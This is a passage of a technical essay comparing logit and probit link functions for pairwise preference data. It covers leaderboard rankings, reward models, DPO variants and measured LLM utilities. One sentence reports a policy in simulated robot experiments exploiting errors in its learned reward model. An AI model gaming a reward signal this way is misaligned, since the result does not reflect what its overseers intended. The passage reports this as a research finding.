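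If the errors are really normal, with true scores $t_i$, then $W_i/n$ approaches $\sum_j\Phi(t_i-t_j)-\tfrac12$ as $n$ grows. This limit increases with $t_i$ for the same reason. Ranking by wins therefore recovers the true order in the limit, and so does the logit model, even though its link is wrong. The same holds for any true link that is increasing and symmetric.

The probit model doesn't rank by win totals, but it does satisfy a property called Pareto efficiency. Suppose A beats B more often than it loses to B, and A has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other option. Pareto efficiency then requires the fit not to place A below B. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) prove that maximum likelihood has this property under any strictly increasing link. If a fit placed B above A, swapping their scores would make the data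 more probable. On an equal schedule with enough data, a truly better option meets the condition against every worse one, so the probit model also finds the true order when the errors are logistic.

With limited data, the models can disagree even on an equal schedule. Suppose each pair among A, B and C is compared 100 times, and A beats B 65 times, A beats C 70 times and B beats C 99 times. The logit model ranks A first because A has 135 wins and B has 134, but the probit model ranks B first. A has 30 more wins than B in their direct comparisons, while B has 29 more wins than A against C. The logit fit weights these two advantages equally. If A and B had equal scores, the probit fit would give the results against C about 14 percent more weight than the direct comparisons, because C is far below both. B's 29 extra wins would then outweigh A's 30.

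### A reversal that more data doesn't cure

A lasting disagreement requires an unequal schedule. Suppose annotators compare only three pairs. X beats R 98 percent of the time, Y beats M 86 percent of the time, and M beats R 86 percent of the time. Either model can reproduce all three win rates exactly, so the scores follow directly from the inverse of each link:

| Score difference | Logit | Probit |
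|---|---|---|
| X above R | 3.89 | 2.05 |
| Y above M | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| M above R | 1.82 | 1.08 |
| Y above R, by addition | 3.63 | 2.16 |

The logit model ranks X above Y, and the probit model reverses that order. Changing the unit of the scores can't remove the disagreement, because it doesn't change either model's order. The logit model has a heavier tail, so it needs a large score difference to explain a 98 percent win rate. The probit model explains the same rate with a difference less than twice the one it needs for 86 percent.

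If the errors are normal, Y is truly better, and further comparisons of the same three pairs only make the logit model more confident in the wrong order. Sparse schedules alone do not cause this. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* shows that maximum likelihood recovers all the scores on quite sparse schedules for both models, but each result assumes that the model's own link is right. (That paper, from 2020, gives the first such guarantee for every individual score in the Thurstone–Mosteller model.)

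The results for Y imply that it would beat R 97.4 percent of the time under the logit model and 98.5 percent under the probit model. The two models rank X and Y differently only if X's win rate against R falls between these figures, which is a fairly narrow range. If Y beat M only 60 percent of the time, and M beat R equally often, the range would be 69.2 to 69.4 percent.

Sampling error can easily hide an effect of this size. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, X leads by 0.26 (standard error 0.26) under the logit model, and Y leads by 0.11 (standard error 0.11) under the probit model. Each lead is about one standard error, so chance influences the order about as much as the choice of link does.

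A few direct comparisons between X and Y also help. The logit model predicts that X will beat Y 56.5 percent of the time, while the probit model predicts 45.7 percent. If an analyst knew the other three win rates exactly, about 130 direct comparisons would on average give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right prediction. Even a small share of direct comparisons can correct the logit model's ranking. If the errors are normal and annotators compare X with Y once for every ten comparisons of each original pair, the logit model will rank Y above X with enough data.

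If annotators compared all six pairs equally often, the win totals would determine whether X or Y ranked higher. With normal errors and 100 comparisons per pair, Y would win about 239 comparisons on average and X about 227. A lasting reversal therefore requires that the two options have different schedules and are connected mainly through other options. Some of their results must also be lopsided enough for the difference between the models' tails to matter, and their scores must be close. A leaderboard can meet these conditions if a new entrant has faced only weak opponents and an established one has faced only strong ones.

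### Majorities and pooled data

Noothigattu and colleagues examine three further properties that one might want a ranking to have. They are concerned with systems that make decisions for a group, such as one that ranks kidney patients from many people's pooled judgements. If the pooled judgements don't follow one random utility model, maximum likelihood loses much of its statistical justification, and the properties of the resulting ranking matter more.

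The first property is monotonicity, which means that adding a win for A over B should not lower A's score or raise B's relative to any other option. Both models satisfy it. The proof is harder for the probit model because a change to one pair moves all the scores at once. It relies on the link being log-concave, which also makes the likelihood concave. Even with monotonicity, a new comparison can change the order of options outside it. In one simulated dataset, adding wins for B over C reverses the order of A and D.

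Both models can contradict the majority, even when the majority preferences form a consistent order. Suppose A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majority order is A, B, C, but both models place B first. With A's score set to 0, the probit fit gives B 0.217 and C −0.751, and the logit fit gives B 0.316 and C −1.256. B's large win over C raises its score above A's, despite A's narrow win over B. This may be reasonable if the answers are noisy measurements of quality, but someone who regards them as votes could fairly object.

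Noothigattu and colleagues measured how common this is by generating random win rates for three options, with each pair compared equally often and the majority always ranking them A, B, C. The probit fit contradicted the majority in 17.8 percent of cases and the logit fit in 16.6 percent. The exact rate for the logit fit, calculated from the win totals, is one in six, and numerical integration gives 17.9 percent for the probit fit. With three options, the probit fit contradicts the majority whenever the logit fit does, so the two models produce different rankings in about 1.3 percent of these datasets. That rate would probably be lower in real data, where win rates tend to follow some underlying order more closely than random numbers do.

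Both models also fail separability, which requires that if A ranks above C in each of two datasets, A also ranks above C in the combined data. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in each dataset, C also beats B by 100 to 1 in the first, and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Each dataset alone puts A slightly ahead of C. In the combined data, the probit model puts C almost one unit above B and B almost one unit above A, because the two 100 to 1 results outweigh A's 12 to 8 record against C. The logit model also ranks C above A. The probit model failed this test for about 1.5 percent of random pairs of datasets on three options with equal schedules.

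These properties give little reason to prefer one link over the other. Noothigattu and colleagues prove the positive results for broad classes of links that include both models, and the failures also occur under both. A ranking that always respects consistent majorities requires a different method, not just a different error distribution.

### Order consistency in reward models

A reward model must score answers that annotators have never compared, so its order depends on the network as well as the schedule. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the order is what developers should care about. They define a learned reward $\hat r$ as order consistent with the true reward $r$ if, for any two prompts with answers $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$,

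$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

$\hat r$ is therefore a strictly increasing function of $r$, so it selects the same best answer from any set as the true reward does. Training on it may still produce a different policy, because many training methods also use the size of the reward.

Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the true rewards are further apart. The probit and logit models both satisfy this assumption.

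A reward model fitted with the wrong link should still be order consistent if the two answers to each prompt are drawn independently from the same language model. The win-total argument then applies because every answer to a prompt has the same distribution of opponents, as in an equal schedule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the logit fit matches each answer's average chance of winning. That average increases with the true reward under any symmetric, increasing link, so the fitted reward ranks the answers to each prompt correctly. The exchange argument gives the same result for a probit fit.

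The argument fails if the pairing is uneven, for example if developers always compare one model's answers with those of a much weaker model. It also doesn't guarantee the right order between answers to different prompts. This doesn't matter when developers use a reward model only to compare answers to the same prompt, as they often do.

Sun and colleagues also prove that if the model's order agrees with at least a fraction $1-\delta\epsilon$ of the labels, it agrees with the true order in at least a fraction $1-4\epsilon-\delta-\kappa$ of comparisons. Here $\kappa$ is the largest share of comparisons allowed to fall below a required level of annotator accuracy. The bound is of little use for ordinary preference data. For a model that agrees with 99 percent of the labels, the most favourable choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ guarantees at most 60 percent agreement with the true order. This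 guarantee requires annotators to be right at least 97.3 percent of the time on nearly all comparisons, but in one of the paper's own examples only about 67.5 percent of the labels are correct. The theorem supports order consistency as a goal more than it explains why reward models achieve it in practice.

A network that is too simple can fail even the weak requirement of Pareto efficiency. For example, a reward based only on length must sometimes rank a longer answer above a shorter one that every annotator prefers, whichever link the developer uses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of analysis to the reward functions used in RLHF.

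A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that repairing the failure may have limited benefits. Two groups of voters, making up 60 and 40 percent of the population, weight two features differently but agree that one particular option is better than another. The survey compares a Bradley–Terry reward, calculated as a weighted sum of the features, with a rule that imposes every unanimous preference as a constraint. The rule's ranking matched the unanimous preference in all 30 runs at every sample size, from 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair. But with enough data, the top-ranked option was equally bad for the less satisfied group under both methods.

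### Bradley–Terry against a classifier

Because picking answers requires only their order, Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method than Bradley–Terry. It labels each preferred answer a winner and each rejected answer a loser, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers, one answer at a time. The predicted log odds of winning serve as the reward. Like ranking by win totals, this method relies on better answers winning more often, which they do if all answers face opponents from the same distribution.

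They tested it in more than 12,000 runs, covering six base language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without additional fine-tuning) and two datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which let them control the rate of wrong labels. In the main comparisons, they used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers to a test prompt, then used the existing reward model to measure how much better the chosen answers were than the base model's ordinary ones.

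With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers lost less performance as errors increased, and did better at higher error rates, up to 38 percent. In a second set of runs, Sun and colleagues held the annotators' reliability fixed and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, and the classifiers did better throughout.

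Sun and colleagues write down Thurstone's model but never fit it, so their results compare Bradley–Terry with a classifier objective, not logit with probit. The results still show something about how much the right link helps, because the simulated annotators chose answers with probabilities from a logistic curve, which is exactly the link Bradley–Terry assumes. Yet at realistic error rates, the Bradley–Terry model picked worse answers than the classifier, which ignores which answers were compared with each other. Fitting a finite sample well apparently mattered more than having the correct error distribution. A different method might do better on labels from people, whose mistakes need not follow a logistic curve.

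The two answers in a comparison usually respond to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues also drew pairs at random from the whole dataset, so that answers to different prompts could be compared. This improved the rewards, especially when the answers to any one prompt were of similar quality. It may also make the choice of link more important, because pairs from different prompts tend to have larger differences in reward, and the two curves diverge in the tails. The annotators were simulated, and people may not judge such pairs as reliably.

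### Chatbot leaderboards

No well-known study seems to have refitted a public chatbot leaderboard with both links and counted the changes in rank. Stern's refits of older datasets suggest the differences would be small, but chatbot leaderboards have many more votes, spread much less evenly across pairs of models.

The closest evidence comes from Ameli and colleagues, who produced 30 rankings of 129 chatbots. They compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and found values from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, two rankings disagree on the order of about 2 percent of pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs of chatbots. Changing only the link would probably reorder fewer pairs than that, but they didn't test this, since all 30 rankings use the logistic curve.

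The size of the effect can be estimated roughly from Bradley–Terry's average loss on these votes, 0.635, which is about what it would be if every favourite had a 67 percent chance of winning. If one chatbot beats a second 67 percent of the time, and the second beats a third equally often, the probit and logit predictions for the first against the third differ by about 6 points on the Elo scale. That would be enough to reorder close competitors if the leaderboard had no direct comparisons. Chatbot Arena has direct votes for 3,455 pairs, about 42 percent of all pairs, which should reduce the difference considerably.

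Ordinary error bars would not show a shift of this kind, because they are calculated as if the link were correct. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, quote a typical interval on Chatbot Arena of about ±2 points. With so many votes, even a small error in the model can be larger than the reported uncertainty.

### Other reasons for a change in rank

Removing a few votes can also reorder close competitors. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes this point about Bradley–Terry leaderboards. Suppose two leading chatbots have each been compared 20,000 times with the same opponents, and one has five more wins. If six of the runner-up's losses to opponents it should beat 90 percent of the time are deleted, each deletion removes 0.9 expected wins but no actual ones. The runner-up's record then improves by 5.4 wins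 relative to expectation, which is enough to put it first. A five-win lead is weak evidence anyway, because chance alone gives each win total a standard deviation of about 70.

A probit leaderboard would probably be slightly easier to overturn in this way, because surprising losses change its scores more. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) studies instability and deliberate manipulation together, again using Bradley–Terry scores.

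The algorithm can affect the ranking even when the link stays the same. Daynauth and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with Elo, which updates two ratings after each vote; Glicko, which also tracks the uncertainty of each rating; and a method that uses a random walker, like the spectral methods described earlier. Their first dataset, SLAM, has 11 chatbots with 501 to 529 votes each. The second, from Chatbot Arena, has 57 chatbots with 954 to 30,416 votes each. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical orders) between Bradley–Terry and each alternative, including a simple ranking by win rate.

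| Compared with Bradley–Terry | SLAM, even schedule | Chatbot Arena, uneven schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Elo | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Glicko | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Random walker | 0.97 | 0.81 |

On the even schedule, the Bradley–Terry order is almost the same as the order by win rate, as expected from the win-total argument. With 11 chatbots, a correlation of 0.98 means about two swaps between neighbours. Bradley–Terry and Glicko disagree much more on the uneven schedule. Both use a logistic curve, and the difference comes from how they handle limited and uneven data.

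Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven leaderboards because it moderates the ratings of newcomers with few votes. Adding a prior to Bradley–Terry or the probit model could have a similar effect. Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because its ratings depend on the order of the votes and on a chosen step size. Averaging over more than 1,000 random orders did not make Elo's rankings stable.

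The largest difference may be between users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations choosing among six chatbots, A to F. In the first, 60 percent of users rank them from A to F and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The second contains ten equal groups whose tastes vary, but every pair of chatbots splits 60 to 40 in the same direction as in the first. Because the two populations produce identical pairwise data, both Bradley–Terry and the probit model give the order A to F for each.

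A user who tries only the top three chatbots, A, B and C, will always find their favourite among them in the second population. In the first, 40 percent of users would prefer F, which is in last place, to all three.

Haghtalab and colleagues detect this problem using local stability, which requires that no more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded chatbot to everything on a list of the top $k$. The first population violates this condition at $k=3$, because 40 percent is more than a third. In experiments derived from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) data, they find that Bradley–Terry rankings can violate it too.

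Their alternative selects chatbots in rounds, concentrating each time on users whom the earlier choices have served badly. It needs a number of comparisons from each user roughly proportional to $k$, rather than a single vote, and a record of which answers came from the same user. The theoretical guarantee for one list allows about $16/k$ of users to be dissatisfied. This exceeds 100 percent for a top ten, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, although Haghtalab and colleagues report much better stability in their experiments.

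## What the choice does to reward sizes and trained policies

Picking the best of several answers, known as best-of-n sampling, requires only an order-consistent reward model. Reward sizes matter when someone weighs a reward against something else. Many training methods penalise the policy, the language model being trained, for moving away from a reference model, and a larger reward gap justifies a larger move. Developers may also average rewards over many prompts to compare two versions of a model, and researchers use score gaps to estimate how much of one good a person or a model would give up for another.

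### From a reward gap to a policy

The usual penalty is a weight $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best policy for a reward $r$ under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by $g$, training multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{g/\beta}$. The table shows this multiplier for $\beta=1$. It gives probit gaps in logit units, so each is 1.702 times the gap in probit units.

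| Win rate of the better answer | Reward gap, logit | Reward gap, probit | Odds multiplier, logit | Odds multiplier, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.18 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.96 | 99 | 52 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 5.26 | 999 | 192 |

A 99.9 percent preference therefore multiplies the odds by 999 under the logit model and by about 190 under the probit model. The effect on the policy's behaviour depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy chooses the better one 99.9 percent of the time under logit and 99.5 percent under probit. If the reference model produces the better answer only once in 1,000 attempts, the trained policy chooses it 50 percent of the time under logit and 16 percent under probit.

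The gaps in the table are for answers that annotators compared directly. If the two answers are instead linked by a chain of five comparisons, with the better answer preferred 75 percent of the time in each, the total gap is 5.49 under logit and 5.74 under probit, so the two models differ much less than in the table.

Tuning $\beta$ can cancel a constant scale factor between the rewards, but not the difference in shape between the two curves. With $\beta=0.76$, the probit reward multiplies the odds by 999 for a 99.9 percent preference, as the logit reward does with $\beta=1$. But for a 75 percent preference, the probit reward multiplies the odds by 4.5, compared with 3.0 for the logit reward.

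The remaining difference can be small. Suppose the reference model gives three answers, A, B and C, equal probability, and in comparisons with C, A wins 99.9 percent of the time and B wins 75 percent. A logit reward with $\beta=5$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 63.9, 20.0 and 16.1 percent. A probit reward with $\beta=3.69$ moves the policy equally far from the reference model and gives probabilities of 63.8, 20.9 and 15.3 percent.

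The choice between logit and probit can change which version of a model has the higher average reward across prompts, and rescaling the rewards doesn't prevent this. Suppose a new version gives one answer that beats the old version's 99.9 percent of the time, but five other answers that each lose to the old version's 75 percent of the time. The total reward rises by $6.91-5\times1.10=1.41$ under logit but falls by $5\times1.15-5.26=0.48$ under probit. A developer choosing by average reward would therefore keep the new version under logit and the old one under probit.

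At a win rate of 100 percent, the reward gap is infinite under both models, and the best policy never produces the losing answer, however large $\beta$ is. Every pair with a single label has an observed win rate of 100 percent, so only generalisation from other pairs and early stopping keep its fitted gap finite. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) mentions methods that optimise a function of the win probability instead of the reward. A bounded function would avoid infinite values, but the policy that people prefer most often need not be the one with the highest average reward.

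### Direct preference optimization under each link

DPO turns the formula for the best policy around. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the margin is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

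Standard DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$. The probit version on the matched scale minimises $-\log\Phi(m/1.702)$.

If training starts from the reference model, every margin is zero at first. The gradient of each label's loss with respect to the margin then has size 0.50 under logit and 0.47 under probit, so the first updates are almost the same, and the two versions diverge only as the margins grow.

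Replacing $\sigma$ with $\Phi$ in the code without the factor of 1.702 would also change the strength of the penalty. A 75 percent preference would then change the policy's log odds by $0.674/\beta$ instead of $1.099/\beta$, about the same as increasing $\beta$ by 60 percent. An experiment that swapped the links at a fixed $\beta$ would mostly measure this effect. A fair test would tune $\beta$ separately for each link and compare the policies at the same divergence from the reference model.

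Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, write a similar objective that accepts either link. They train neural networks to solve problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Instead of penalising distance from a reference model, they reward the policy for keeping its choices varied, with weight $\alpha$. The probability that solution $\tau_1$ beats $\tau_2$ is then

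$$P(\tau_1\text{ beats }\tau_2)=G\big(\alpha[\log\pi(\tau_1\mid x)-\log\pi(\tau_2\mid x)]\big),$$

where $G$ is $\sigma$ or $\Phi$.

In this setting a computer measures each route, so the shorter one always wins. The link therefore does not describe anyone's errors, and neither link has a finite best fit. The choice of link affects only how strongly each comparison changes the policy. If one link did better on such problems, that would be evidence about the speed or stability of training, but little evidence about human annotators.

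The label is also the same whether a route is shorter by a metre or a kilometre. Pan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because ordinary reinforcement learning slows down when the remaining differences in route length become small. But a developer who wanted the policy to favour large improvements more strongly would lose useful information.

### Estimating the link along with the policy

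A developer who trusts neither curve can leave the link function unspecified. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is an unknown increasing function of the difference between their rewards. The developer sets a limit on the average divergence from the reference model instead of choosing $\beta$. The scale of the rewards then doesn't affect the trained policy, because doubling every reward also doubles the $\beta$ at which the divergence equals the limit.

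The relative sizes of reward gaps still matter, and comparisons can identify them even when the link is unknown. For any three answers to a prompt, the reward gap between the first and the third must equal the sum of the two gaps in between. Stretching the large gaps and changing the link to compensate would leave every win rate unchanged, but the gaps would no longer add up. With enough variety in the answers, the only change that keeps the sums correct is multiplying every gap by the same positive number. The earlier method for telling the probit and logit models apart with chains of three options relied on the same fact.

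Kallus turns this into three training methods, all of which use the DPO margin but do not fix the curve:

- Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds, for each candidate policy, the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. The best curve is a step function, which a standard algorithm finds quickly.
- Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates a smooth curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar margins. This curve may slope either way, so a reward and its negative fit equally well. The method settles the direction afterwards by checking that larger margins go with more wins.
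- Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares pairs with other pairs. If the first answer won in one pair and lost in another, its lead over the second answer should usually be larger in the pair it won.

The practical version of RSPO replaces the DPO loss on one label with a loss on two labels at a time, $\log(1+e^{-(m_i+m_j)})$. A label with a small negative margin then adds little to the loss when it is combined with one that has a large positive margin, so the relative sizes of the margins matter. A method that only maximised the number of labels the policy matched would learn which answer in each pair is better but not by how much.

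The guarantees require that the network can represent the best policy, that the training pairs cover the answers the reference model produces, and that the error distribution is the same for every prompt and answer. Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the best policy as the data grow, but gives no rate. For simple classes of policies, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO fall roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ labels, about as fast as if the link were known. For one richer class, the bound falls like $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels for OSPO and 4,096 times for RSPO. These results assume that the methods find the exact optimum, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

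Two experiments test the idea with simulated annotators. In both, the true link is an equal mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions by an amount $s$:

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big).$$

At $s=0$ this is an ordinary logistic curve. At $s=1.5$, the better answer wins only 56 percent of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1, 75 percent when they differ by 1.5, and 94 percent when they differ by 2.

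The first experiment trained small networks to choose among 10 actions, using 1,000 comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times. All the methods did well at $s=0$. DPO became worse as $s$ increased, and so did RSPO, because its practical version still uses a logistic loss. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO earned less reward but was barely affected by the link.

The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with an existing reward model supplying the true rewards. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from logistic. The other methods were less affected, although the results for PSPO and OSPO were noisy. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because the experiment was repeated only four times.

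These experiments do not include a probit link, and the links they include differ from the logistic curve far more than the probit does. A logistic curve that matches the $s=1.5$ link at 75 percent is off by up to 0.14 elsewhere, while the probit and logit curves stay within 0.01 of each other on the matched scale. DPO therefore probably loses much more in these tests than it would on labels with normal errors. Unknown-link methods may be more useful for handling lapses. If annotators flip a coin on a fixed share of comparisons, the win rate still increases with the reward difference, and the estimated curve can level off where the win rate does.

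### Using only the direction of a preference

Zhang and Ying avoid estimating either the link or the rewards. Their algorithm, Sign-SZPO, is for general reinforcement learning, where a policy controls something like a robot and an evaluator compares recordings of its behaviour. Each update has four steps:

1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and the changed policy to produce $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ episodes in each batch.
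3. Ask the evaluator which batch in each pair is better.
4. Move the parameters in the random direction if the changed policy won most of the comparisons, and in the opposite direction otherwise.

A single update is often poor, but on average the updates point towards higher reward. The algorithm does not use the size of the evaluator's preference, so it does not need the link function.

Batches are necessary because the policy that wins most single episodes may not have the highest average reward. Suppose the changed policy gains 1 point in four episodes out of five and loses 10 points in the fifth. It wins most comparisons of single episodes, but its average reward is 1.2 points lower. An evaluator who judged the average of a large batch would notice the drop, although Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to average many episodes accurately.

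Their theorem assumes a smooth link that is increasing, symmetric and not flat at zero, and a policy whose average reward changes smoothly with its parameters. After $T$ updates, the expected slope of the average reward, which is zero at a peak, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{G'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the smallest difference in average reward that the evaluator can reliably detect from batches of $D$ episodes. The middle term depends on the link only through its slope at zero, $G'(0)$. On the matched scale, this slope is 0.426 per probit unit for logit and 0.399 for probit, which changes the term by about 3 percent. The factor $\sqrt d$ is a bigger obstacle for language models, since it is about 89,000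 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with evaluators whose link was either logistic or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Each update compared one single episode with another, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The table gives the final average reward. ZPG, an earlier method of theirs, uses the assumed link to estimate reward differences. The evolution strategy keeps whichever version of the policy the evaluator prefers.

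| Method | Link it assumes | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | logistic | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | logistic | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | none | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | logistic | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
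| Sign-SZPO | none | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the labels changed from logistic to linear, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 on one and 248 on the other. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to its wrong assumption about the link function. Some of the effect may come from the labels themselves, since the evolution strategy assumes no link function and still lost 414 points on Hopper.

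The method mattered far more than the link. The approach closest to standard RLHF, which trains a reward model first, did badly even when its logistic assumption was correct, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

### Exchange rates from a language model's choices

The probit model has also been used to measure language models' own preferences, where the size of a score has a direct interpretation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They repeated most questions ten times, varied the order of the two options, and fitted

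$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu_x$ is the score of outcome $x$, which they call its utility, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of its error. This is Thurstone's Case III, with uncorrelated errors and unequal spreads.

The separate variances add more flexibility than the normal curve does. For 500 outcomes, the ordinary probit or logit model has 499 free parameters, and the model with separate variances has 998. Suppose A scores 1 and B and C both score 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 2 for C. A then beats B 92 percent of the time but beats C only 69 percent of the time. The ordinary models would predict the same win rate against both, because B and C have the same score. A logistic curve with a variance for each option could also reproduce this pattern, and Ameli and colleagues used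 such a model for chatbots. Unequal variances also violate the assumption behind Kallus's methods that the win rate depends only on the difference between scores.

Mazeika and colleagues obtained exchange rates by fitting the curve $a_X\ln N+b_X$ to the utility of $N$ units of a good $X$, then calculating what quantities of two goods have equal utility. If $a$ is the same for both goods, one unit of $Y$ is worth $e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$ units of $X$. They report an exchange rate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, of roughly 10 lives in the United States to one in Japan.

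Multiplying every score by the same constant does not change the result of this formula, but switching between logit and probit does, because their scores are not proportional. Suppose a model chooses to save ten people over one from the same country 99 percent of the time, and one person from country $Y$ over one from country $X$ 75 percent of the time. With equal variances, the estimated value of a life in $Y$ is 1.73 lives in $X$ under logit and 1.95 under probit.

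The variances can matter much more. If the errors in the comparison between countries have twice the standard deviation of those within a country, the probit gap between the countries doubles and the exchange rate rises from 1.95 to its square, 3.80. A researcher could reduce the dependence on both assumptions by varying the numbers until the model chooses each option half the time, because the two utilities are then equal under either link, whatever the variances.

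Mazeika and colleagues tested how robust the fitted scores were for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into other languages, changed the spelling, punctuation, wording and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. They also varied the number of repetitions and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The scores correlated strongly across these versions. The correlations were above 0.99 across temperatures, but changing the number of repetitions had more effect.

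None of these checks refits the choices with a logistic curve or with equal variances. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee stable exchange rates, because those depend on exponentials of small differences between particular scores. The temperature check is an especially weak test. For a fixed prompt, the temperature divides the log odds between the answers "A" and "B", so much of its effect is to rescale the scores, which doesn't affect the correlation.

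The paper's main test of fit measures how often the scores predict the preferred outcome in pairs left out of the fit, so it checks the order of the scores but not their sizes. Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that depends on sizes, comparing the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. They found that the two were closer in more capable models. A nonlinear change to the utility scale would generally disturb this agreement, so repeating the test with a logit fit would be a useful comparison, provided that the models value lotteries by averaging.

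Critics may object that the choices partly reflect the order of the options, since even GPT-4o sometimes answers "A" whichever outcome comes first. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o always answers "A" when choosing between \$3,000 and a car, but consistently takes the money at \$10,000 and the car at \$1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the "A" answers into a 50–50 split, and they show that this improves predictions for other pairs. These results are good evidence that the answers contain a stable preference, but they also mean that some of the inconsistency in the data comes from a fixed habit rather than the random error that the statistical model assumes.

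The wording of the question also complicates the answers. It describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. News that doctors have saved ten people also implies that ten people were ill, so the answer may reflect what the model infers about the rest of the world as well as how it values the lives. No choice of link can separate the two.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

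Some recent reward models predict a whole distribution of possible scores for each answer. In the model from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the preferred answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

$$P(y_c\text{ beats }y_r)=\sum_{s}p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t).$$

With a continuous scale, Gumbel distributions of fixed shape give the Bradley–Terry model, and normal distributions with separate means and variances give the model in *Utility Engineering*. The rating model can also represent an answer that divides annotators, using a distribution with one peak at a high rating and another at a low one. Because the rating scale has a top and a bottom, even a unanimous preference gives a finite reward gap.

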